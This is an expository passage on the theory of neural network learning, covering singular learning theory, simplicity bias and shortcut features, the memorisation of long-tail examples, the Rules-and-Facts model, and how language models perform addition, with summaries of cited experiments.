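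### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many settings of the weights give the same function, predicts similar switches for a Bayesian learner. After n examples, such a learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss. Adding this up over all the settings near a solution shows how strongly the learner favours that solution. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the total, so lower is better. For large n it is approximately

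nL + λ ln n

The local learning coefficient λ measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n examples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's matter, because e^(−nL) is far smaller elsewhere. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is about λ ln n.

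If changing a single weight by w adds w² to the loss, the extra loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If d weights each affect the loss in this way, λ is d/2. A weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing to λ.

Weights that multiply each other can also make λ smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a loss a²b², with a and b both between −1 and 1. If either weight is zero, the loss is zero whatever the other weight is. Settings with a loss of at most 0.0001 fill 5.6% of the square of possible values, compared with 0.008% if the loss were a² + b². λ is ½ for a²b², compared with 1 for a² + b².

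Now suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.40 and a λ of 50. Their free energies are:

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 569 | 745 |
| 3,232 | 1,697 | 1,697 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,461 |

The simple solution is more probable at first, but its loss is higher by 0.1 per example, while the complex solution's extra penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. The switch is abrupt because the difference in free energy between the two solutions equals their log-odds. At 3,100 examples the simple solution is about 100,000 times as probable as the complex one, and at 3,400 the complex one is about 2.5 million times as probable.

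Carroll and colleagues use this trade-off to explain their regression results. With very few tasks, memorising has a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so networks should memorise from the start. With an intermediate number, memorising has the higher λ, so networks should learn ridge regression first and then switch to memorising. With many tasks, memorising has only a slightly lower loss but a much higher λ, so the switch should come very late.

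To test this, they estimated λ for their trained networks by making small random changes to the weights, keeping them near the solution, and measuring the average rise in loss. The λ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression around the point where temporary generalisation began. Above 32 tasks it levelled off, which the explanation does not predict. This may have happened because those networks only partly reached the memorising predictor.

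### From λ to compressed size

The penalty λ ln n can also be read as a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that, if the model can represent the true distribution of the data, there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds the ideal by about λ ln n. A less formal argument gives the precision that each weight needs if rounding is to raise the loss by at most ε:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

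A network with a million weights and an ε of 1/1,024 needs about 5 bits per weight if λ is 500,000, the largest value for a network of this size. If λ is 50,000, it needs half a bit per weight on average.

The Pythia experiments tested this relation on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints during training, the researchers found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98. Both quantities increase during training, so a shared trend could explain part of this fit. The estimates of λ also depend on the method's settings, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers.

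### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. *Math for AI safety* calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to stages in ordinary training is a conjecture.

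Some of the results above do not fit the formula well. The formula implies that networks always adopt a more accurate solution eventually, yet the regression networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a declining ability to learn, or a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but they could not determine which. A Bayesian learner also counts every example in full, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues needed the exponent 1 − α to make evidence build up more slowly.

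Grokking is another difficulty. *Patterning* (2026) explains that a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lower λ when losses are equal. If the addition rule has a lower λ than the memorised table, the two main terms of the formula don't explain why the network learns the table first. Smaller terms omitted from the approximation could allow this order, but a more direct explanation is how fast gradient descent learns each solution.

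The link has some theoretical support. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise and a small learning rate. Among equally good solutions, this process drifts towards those with more free directions in weight space, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows gradient descent directly, in the limit of very small steps. The model's training loss falls whatever the number of tasks, but its test loss rises with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. Gradient descent can therefore produce this dependence on the number of tasks without any Bayesian assumption.

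The path training takes between two solutions can matter, as well as the solutions themselves. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each input contained two labelled characters and a third to label, from the same class as one of the first two. Early in training, the networks copied the label of the matching character. Later they recalled the third character's label from training, but only if that label appeared in the input.

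Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, and the switch from copying to recall took place in the first. Singh and colleagues found that a network trained on data that only copying could solve learned slowly, but learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original data. Copying therefore appeared early partly because training towards recall was already forming a second layer that both strategies could use. Comparing only the loss and complexity of the two finished solutions would not reveal this. Singh and colleagues could also make copying last by using exactly the same image for the matching character and the one to be labelled. Copying was then as accurate as recall, so the networks kept the strategy they had learned first.

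## When the simplest fit is the wrong rule

A network trained to tell water birds from land birds can get most photographs right by checking for water in the background. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from work by Shiori Sagawa and others. A person would look at the bird's beak and feet and still recognise a duck on a lawn, but a network that has learned only to detect water would classify it as a land bird.

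A shortcut is a simple feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. For example, if the training photographs show water behind every water bird and no others, the rules "water bird" and "picture with water" fit the data equally well, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If it learns to detect water, test photographs from the same source will not reveal the mistake, because they pair birds with backgrounds in the same way.

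Shortcuts also occur in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on marks identifying the hospital, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than others. The early language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether they share words, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). Simplicity bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a model can serve some groups worse than others, even when the data is balanced, just because their examples are more complex for it.

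### How a shortcut gets ahead

This can happen in a linear model with two inputs, even when the right feature is perfectly reliable. Let the label y be +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and let a be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The inputs are β_c·y from the bird and β_s·a from the background, where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two signals. The background matches the bird with probability α.

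If both weights start at zero, each first grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. This average is β_c for the bird and β_s(2α − 1) for the background, so the background's weight grows faster when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

In the simulations of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the trained model's behaviour changed where this condition began to hold. Suppose the background signal is three times as strong as the bird's and matches it 95% of the time. The background's weight then starts growing 2.7 times as fast as the bird's. A water bird on land gets a score proportional to 1 − 2.7 × 3 = −7.1, so the model classifies it as a land bird.

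The 5% of exceptions eventually correct this. The maximum-margin classifier for these data does not use the background, and gradient descent converges to it, but at the very slow logarithmic rate described earlier.

Networks can also prefer a simple feature that is less accurate than the alternatives. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset with 50 features per example. A single threshold on the first feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 features predicted it with 100% accuracy but required six thresholds, because the two classes alternated across seven bands.

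Small networks scored about 95% on test data. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the first feature between examples, accuracy fell to chance (50%), while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. Yet networks trained without the first feature reached 100%, so they could learn the bands. The original networks also fitted at least 98% of the training examples, more than the first feature alone allows. Presumably they memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a second rule.

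### The description length of a feature

Marty and colleagues use the two-part code to predict which feature a network will choose. Their idealised learner picks the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is how many more bits per label p needs, on average, than the best possible predictions. The penalty for complexity is fixed, while the penalty for poor predictions grows with each training example. The formula that Wurgaft and colleagues used for in-context learning works the same way, except that the second penalty grows with each training step.

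Suppose the bird photographs come from several photographers, each with favourite places for each kind of bird. One model could look only at the background, and another only at the bird's shape. A third could recognise each photographer's style and use it to interpret the background. Suppose the background model takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, the shape model takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 per label, and the photographer model takes 5,000 bits and needs none. Storing the labels in a table takes one bit per label. The totals are as follows.

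| Examples | Stored labels | Background | Shape | Photographer's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **100** | 150 | 1,010 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **600** | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | **2,000** | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,100 | 11,000 | **5,000** |

With 100 examples, memorising gives the shortest description, because no rule saves more than it takes to describe. With more examples, a rule based on the background gives the shortest description until about 2,250 examples, and then a rule based on the shape does until 40,000. Only the shape rule would work on a new photographer's pictures, so on this account a network is most robust with an intermediate amount of data.

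### Coloured digits with a watermark

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. Each image belonged to one of two environments, which corresponded to the photographers. In the first environment, images labelled "low" had green digits and images labelled "high" had red ones; in the second, the colours were swapped. Some images also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, chosen from a set of random patterns used only in the image's environment. A network that recognises the watermark can identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour, but it first has to memorise all the patterns.

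The researchers tested the two switches separately:

| | Colour or shape | Shape or watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images from each environment | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Accuracy from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy from shape alone | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy from watermark and colour | no watermark | 100% |

Shape is only 85% accurate in the second set-up because the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random.

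In the first set-up, networks relied on colour, a simple shortcut, when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In the second, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark, a complex shortcut, as the dataset grew further. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could sometimes keep a network from learning complex shortcuts, though choosing the limit would require knowing the dataset size at which each switch happens.

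Predicting the switches requires an estimate of L(p) for each feature. Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features so that a network could learn only the one of interest. They then applied prequential coding, the block-by-block method that Yang, Shi and colleagues also used:

L(p) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)]

Here pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that a network trained on the earlier examples assigns to the correct label yᵢ, and p_N(yᵢ) is the final network's probability for it. If the networks need 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 examples and 0.2 bits after that, L(p) is 800 bits. A feature is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. The researchers also included partly trained networks among the candidates, such as networks that recognise only the rough outlines of digits.

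They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. They defined the observed switch as the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. As the theory predicts, networks switched to shape on smaller datasets when colour was less reliable, and switched to the watermark on larger datasets when watermark patterns were added. However, the networks switched gradually, while the idealised learner switches all at once.

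The correlation is high, but the prediction and the observation are not fully independent, because the description lengths come from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone. The experiment therefore shows that this learning speed predicts which feature a network uses when more than one is available. That is useful, but weaker than showing that networks minimise description length. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because the method requires training from scratch at many dataset sizes. The features were easier to separate than most real ones.

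### Tasks that need a different bias

With a shortcut, the simplest function is wrong because of how the data was collected. In other tasks, the correct function is too irregular for a network biased towards simple ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks by learning the activation function from the data. They chose this method because earlier work had found that ReLU is largely responsible for this bias.

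The activation function was a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the line fixed. An outer loop then moved the points to improve the network's performance on held-out data, and the process restarted with new random weights and a new split of the data. The resulting activation function suits the dataset rather than one particular network.

For image classification, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. A search starting from ReLU produced a smooth version that closely resembles the widely used GELU. Teney, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the usual bias is close to the best for these tasks.

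The results were different elsewhere:

- **Regression:** Networks had to output the class of an image as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of a probability for each class. Learned functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
- **Tables of data:** On 16 datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Small changes in a table, such as the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some of them it was low.
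- **Modular arithmetic:** For addition modulo 27, the learned function looked like a sine wave. Networks using it generalised about ten times faster than ReLU networks, with almost no delay after fitting the training data, though some later lost accuracy.

The last result fits the rotation algorithm, which needs cosines that a ReLU network has to approximate with straight line segments. It also suggests that the long delay in grokking comes partly from a mismatch between architecture and task. The networks were small and fully connected, so the results do not show how much a large transformer would gain from a different activation function.

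### Unlearning a simple rule

A network that has learned a simple rule may be slow to give it up, even when the training data contradict it. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, studied this in 207 people and 207 small networks. The task was to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs covered every combination of two wing types, two body patterns and two antenna types. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for two.

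All learners saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but in different orders. Each network received the same sequence as one of the people. The table shows the share of learners who followed the rule and its exceptions at the final test.

| Order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then more and more exceptions | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Mixed throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Many exceptions first, then fewer and fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

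Starting with the rule made the bias worse at first. The networks' accuracy on exceptions fell to about 22%, far below chance, because they applied the rule to every bug. Their accuracy recovered as exceptions became more frequent and ended higher than that of networks trained on a constant mixture.

Rubruck and colleagues explain this by compression inside the network. After the first block of trials, the hidden layer represented all eight bugs almost entirely along one line, which corresponded to the rule. Features the network has discarded produce little activity and therefore weak gradients, so they are hard to relearn. The hidden layer's effective number of dimensions at the end had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on the exceptions. Gradually adding exceptions raised the average number of dimensions, but only from 2.27 to 2.37.

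If this explanation is right, the order should matter more for learners that start with a more compressed representation. In a second experiment, networks first learned to sort different bugs using either one feature or a combination of two. The hidden layers of the one-feature networks used 1.09 dimensions, and those of the two-feature networks used 2.93. On the original task, starting with the rule raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points in the one-feature networks and 1.8 points in the two-feature networks. This difference disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer so that its representation could not change.

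The same held for 1,027 people. The better order raised the share who mastered the exceptions by the last block from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature training, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature training. The freezing experiment is good evidence that compression causes the effect in networks, but the evidence for people is indirect because Rubruck and colleagues inferred compression from reaction times. They also note that ordering the examples usually brings little or no benefit in standard network training.

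### Training a set of different models

One way to find features that a network ignores is to train several networks and force them to differ. Different random starting weights are not enough. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) showed this with images made of four tiles, each from a different dataset and each enough to predict the label. All 32 ordinary networks used only the tile with a handwritten digit.

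Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues then trained the networks together, with a penalty for similarity. For each training image, they calculated how a small change in each input feature would affect each network's answer, and penalised pairs that were sensitive to the same changes. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in the set when only one tile predicts the label. Guessing would score 50%.

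| Informative tile | Ordinary training, 32 networks | With penalty, 96 networks | Trained on that tile alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Animal or vehicle | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

The gains were much smaller on real photographs. In one test, networks trained on pictures of activities in one setting, such as climbing on rock, then had to recognise the same activities in another, such as climbing on ice. The penalty raised the best network's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%.

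Someone still has to choose the best network, and they cannot do so from the training data, because all the networks fit them. If birds always appear against blue sky, the data don't show whether the task is to recognise birds or sky. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a few pictures taken under other conditions or a person who knows which part of the image matters. The learned activation functions have the same limitation. Teney, Jiang and colleagues could steer networks towards the harder tile of a similar image, but only by using held-out images in which that tile alone predicted the label. With enough training, even those networks came to rely mainly on the digit.

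In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to automate the search for new features. The first method trained a network, found the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, and barred the next network from using them. On images that paired a digit with a car or truck, later networks began to use the vehicle, but their overall accuracy fell. On larger image networks, the method was hardly better than training with different random starts.

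A second method, which penalised networks for having similar internal representations, worked better on images. Yunis trained sets of networks on ImageNet and used their combined features to classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose from 29.8% with ordinary sets to 35.7%. For language models, neither this penalty nor several alternatives gave a clear improvement on text from a new source. Yunis suggests that the language models' representations became superficially different while their predictions stayed the same.

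### Rebalancing the data

Other remedies use information about the shortcut during training. If each photograph is labelled with its background as well as its bird, researchers can divide the data into four groups, including the rare water birds on land. Delzer and Bender compare several ways to use such groups. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting refits only the last layer of the trained network, using a small set with equal numbers from each group. This is quick, and it can work if the network has learned the right feature but gives it too little weight.

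Both methods depend on group labels, which are rarely available. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but this worked poorly when features were complex or groups were very small. Rare groups also have few validation examples, which makes it hard to choose the best settings for a method. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in their tests, which combined small datasets with strong shortcuts. It adds training images altered just enough to change the network's answer, with the aim of breaking the link between shortcut and label. Delzer and Bender also note that independent comparisons of earlier remedies gave mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes did as well or better.

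Invariant risk minimisation uses data from several environments and favours features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. A shortcut's relation to the label has to vary between environments, because the method cannot distinguish a shortcut that holds in all of them from a reliable feature.

Yunis knows of no general solution to simplicity bias and says that the current practice for language models is to train on large, varied datasets. Marty and colleagues' theory explains why variety helps. In the bird example, suppose that with photographs from more places, relying on the background takes 0.9 extra bits per label instead of 0.5. The switch to shape then comes at 1,125 examples instead of 2,250. More photographs by the same people in the same places would not make the switch come earlier or later, and beyond 40,000 examples they would favour the model that recognises the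 photographer.

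## Rules and facts in the same network

Some answers don't follow from any rule. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France does not help with the capital of Peru, so a model has to store each capital separately. English past tenses need both a rule and stored exceptions. A short rule turns "jump" into "jumped" and works for most verbs, even newly invented ones, but "went" has to be stored separately. In the two-part code, the shortest description of the past tense is the rule plus a list of exceptions.

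Linguists and cognitive scientists have long debated whether people use one mechanism or two to apply rules and remember facts, as Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) recount in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A transformer has to do both with a single set of weights.

### Rare subgroups that appear once

Memorising can also help with tasks that seem to depend on general features, such as recognising birds. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that penguins differ from other birds in many ways, so a network that adjusted its general features to fit them might get other birds wrong. Storing the penguin as an exception can preserve the general rule.

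*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why a classifier may need to memorise even training examples that look useless. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. One subgroup might be a single species photographed from one angle. A few subgroups are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A network may misclassify a rare subgroup until it has trained on at least one example from it.

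Suppose 89% of bird photographs belong to common subgroups and the rest belong to the rarer subgroups below. A network trained on 1,000 photographs gets each rarer subgroup wrong unless it memorises an example from that subgroup.

| | Uncommon subgroups | Very rare subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subgroups | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of all photographs, each | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Expected number with exactly one training photograph | 36.8 | 9.9 |
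| Gain in test accuracy from memorising those photographs | 3.7 points | 0.01 points |

Almost all the benefit comes from the uncommon subgroups, but a single photograph does not show how common its subgroup is. To gain the 3.7 points, the network therefore has to memorise all 47 or so of these photographs, including the ten that contribute almost nothing.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on each one that the network fails to fit:

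expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that exactly one training example comes from it. In the table it is about 0.08%. Feldman's own example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subgroup. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is roughly 15%, and an algorithm that does not memorise these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

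The result depends on many subgroups each having a frequency of around one in n, where n is the number of training examples. If every subgroup were either common or far rarer than that, memorising single examples would have almost no benefit.

The argument also covers some mislabelled examples. If a mislabelled photograph is the only one from its subgroup, the network has no better evidence than the label, so it should memorise the label. If the subgroup has many other photographs, they show what the label should be, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

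Earlier theories of benign interpolation showed only that fitting noise can be harmless. Feldman points out that in the settings they studied, methods that don't fit the noise do at least as well, so these theories cannot explain why the best classifiers fit nearly all their training data. Arpit and colleagues concluded that memorisation is unnecessary, because some forms of regularisation made random labels harder to fit without much loss of accuracy on true ones. Feldman replies that almost all of their regularised networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so they must have memorised many labels.

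Training with differential privacy offers more direct evidence. This method limits how much any single example can affect the network, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Other work found that accuracy fell more for less common subgroups, as the theory predicts. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

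### Measuring memorisation by retraining

Feldman defines how strongly a training procedure memorises the label of example i as

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i]

For a typical photograph, both probabilities might be close to 1, so the difference is close to 0. For a mislabelled photograph, the first might be 0.99 and the second 0.02, a difference of 0.97. The average of this difference over examples and datasets equals the expected generalisation gap, so a network with a large gap has memorised many labels.

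Directly measuring how much a network memorises each of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100 for *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, each on a random 70% of the images. About 1,400 networks had trained on any given ImageNet image and 600 had not, so the same set of runs gave estimates for every image.

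About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. These were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images. Removing the memorised images therefore did slightly more harm, even though they included most of the mislabelled ones.

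The theory also predicts that a memorised image should help the network classify a few specific test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet in which training on a memorised image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on just one training image.

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this drop came from the test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The strongest pairs, with an influence above 40 points, were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which result from flawed data collection. But more than 80% of the pairs had less influence than that, and these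 usually showed similar objects in different photographs.

Networks can store memorised labels in layers before the last. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze all but its last layer, and repeated their memorisation experiment by retraining only that layer. The number of images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already placed each memorised image close to others with the same label, so the last layer could classify it without having trained on it.

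Memorised examples may also be useful in combination. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks can combine rare features they have memorised separately. Memorising can also help early in training. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes experiments in which a network learned attention patterns faster when a few "celebrity" entities were repeated frequently, and then used those patterns for other entities.

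### A smooth fit with narrow exceptions

A network can hold both a rule and its exceptions only if it can change its output for one input without changing it for most others. Some interpolating models do this by adding a narrow, "spiky" component to the simple component that makes the predictions.

Linear regression shows how one model can hold both a rule and memorised data. Suppose each of 100 training examples has one strong input, with variance 1, and a million weak inputs, each with variance one millionth. The label equals the strong input plus random noise of about size 1. The exact fit with the smallest norm gives the strong input a weight of about 0.99, close to the correct value of 1, and uses the weights on the weak inputs to memorise the noise.

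Each example's million faint inputs identify it like a fingerprint. The fit reproduces each label exactly by attaching the label's noise to that example's fingerprint. A new example's fingerprint barely overlaps with the stored ones, so the 100 stored errors shift its prediction by only about √(100/1,000,000), or 0.01. With 10,000 faint inputs and the same total variance, the shift would be about 0.1.

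The variances of the faint inputs also have to be small enough. If they were 100 times larger, the fit would also use the faint inputs to explain half of the rule, and the weight on the strong input would fall to about 0.5. In general, an exact fit is harmless in linear regression when there are few strong directions and very many weak ones with a small enough total variance, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin explain in the survey *Deep learning* (2021).

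These narrow exceptions would be of little use in Feldman's theory, where storing one photograph has to improve predictions for the rest of its subgroup. The exception must therefore cover similar photographs without disturbing the rule. Feldman proves that this is possible for linear classifiers when subgroups differ enough from each other, and argues that it is likely for deep networks.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

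In the theory of benign interpolation, what the narrow component stores is noise, and nobody checks whether the network can recall it. Farné and colleagues studied a case where recall matters. In their model, the inputs x are lists of d random numbers, and each training label is +1 or −1:

- With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule, y = sign(w⋆·x), where w⋆ is a fixed list of weights that the learner has to discover.
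- With probability ε, the label is a fact, which means it is random.

The learner is not told which labels are facts and cannot distinguish them from errors, since each label contradicts the rule with probability ε/2. Facts differ from errors only in how Farné and colleagues score the result. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner's answer differs from the rule. The memorisation error is the share of facts that the learner gets wrong. A learner that knew the rule perfectly and nothing else would have a memorisation error of 50%.

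A linear model trained with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights recalls more facts when the penalty is weak and learns the rule better when it is moderate, but no value of λ makes the error low on both the facts and the rule. The model has no spare capacity, because each weight it adjusts to fit a fact is also part of its rule.

Kernel methods have that capacity. They predict a label from the input's similarity to every training example, and they behave like an extremely wide network whose first layer is random and fixed. Let K(ρ) be the similarity that the method assigns to two inputs with correlation ρ. Two numbers determine both errors:

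μ₁² = K′(0)  and  μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first measures how the similarity changes with the slight correlations between different inputs, which the method uses to learn the rule. The second is how much more similar an input is to itself than a straight line would predict. The method can use this extra similarity to change its answer for one training example while barely changing its other answers.

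Any kernel with μ⋆ above zero can recall every fact if the penalty is close to zero. How well it then learns the rule depends on the ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆. When training minimises squared error, the best ratio is

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This ratio is about 1.03 if 10% of the labels are facts and 0.83 if 20% are, so more facts require relatively more storage. At exactly this ratio, one model recalls all the facts and learns the rule as well as any kernel in this family can. A kernel with a higher ratio can learn the rule equally well, but only with a stronger penalty, which makes it forget some facts. A kernel with a lower ratio recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well. The ratio is 1.66 for the kernel that corresponds to ReLU and 3.25 for one based on an S-shaped activation function.

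With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the best ratio gives perfect recall and a generalisation error of 20.8%. The lowest error any method could achieve, even if it ignored the facts, is 20.1%, so storing the facts raises the error very little here. With more data, the kernel's error falls more slowly than the lowest possible error. Using 100 times as many examples eventually cuts the kernel's error to a tenth of its previous value and the lowest possible error to a hundredth. Farné and colleagues do not know whether any network can match the faster rate and also recall the facts.

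Networks of limited width lie between these cases. A network with a random first layer can recall every fact only if it is wide enough, and a wider network can achieve lower values of both errors at once.

### Learned features on real images

Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were random labels for pictures of cars. The training set had 6,144 images, including 1,228 of cars. They trained convolutional networks without weight decay, froze every layer but the last, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths.

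With a random, untrained two-layer network, the penalty that worked best for new cats and dogs made the network forget a substantial share of the car labels. Training the two layers improved both recall of the car labels and accuracy on new cats and dogs, but did not remove the trade-off. Among four-layer networks with about the same number of weights, the one that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its stored label.

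A simple last layer could therefore recover both the rule and the facts from the trained four-layer network's features. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorisation takes place largely in the earlier layers. Farné and colleagues stress that the experiment does not show that depth alone makes the difference. The task was also easier in one respect than many real tasks, because cars look nothing like cats and dogs, so a network could store the car labels in features that cats and dogs hardly activate. Irregular verbs are harder to separate from regular ones in this way because the two look much alike.

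### Addition in language models

A language model trained on ordinary text could add by recalling sums from its training data, by applying a general procedure it has learned, such as carrying digits, or by doing something in between. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influence one another.

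Researchers found that the network adds two numbers along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, in this example at about 92. The other finds the last digit, using a stored entry for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

The stored entry belongs to the table of one-digit sums that children learn at school. A table of last digits for all 100 pairs of digits takes about 330 bits, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 takes about 76,000. Claude's method contains a small memorised table within a more general procedure. The last digit is also the remainder after division by 10, so the method partly resembles that of networks trained on modular addition, which combine several approximate remainders.

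The same entry was active in texts that do not look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped the model predict that an observation of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a journal citation, it helped the model work out the year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

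When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the textbook method of carrying the 1. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it uses. Tracing, however, captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the individual neurons that four open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) use for arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most correct answers to a given type of problem, such as addition.

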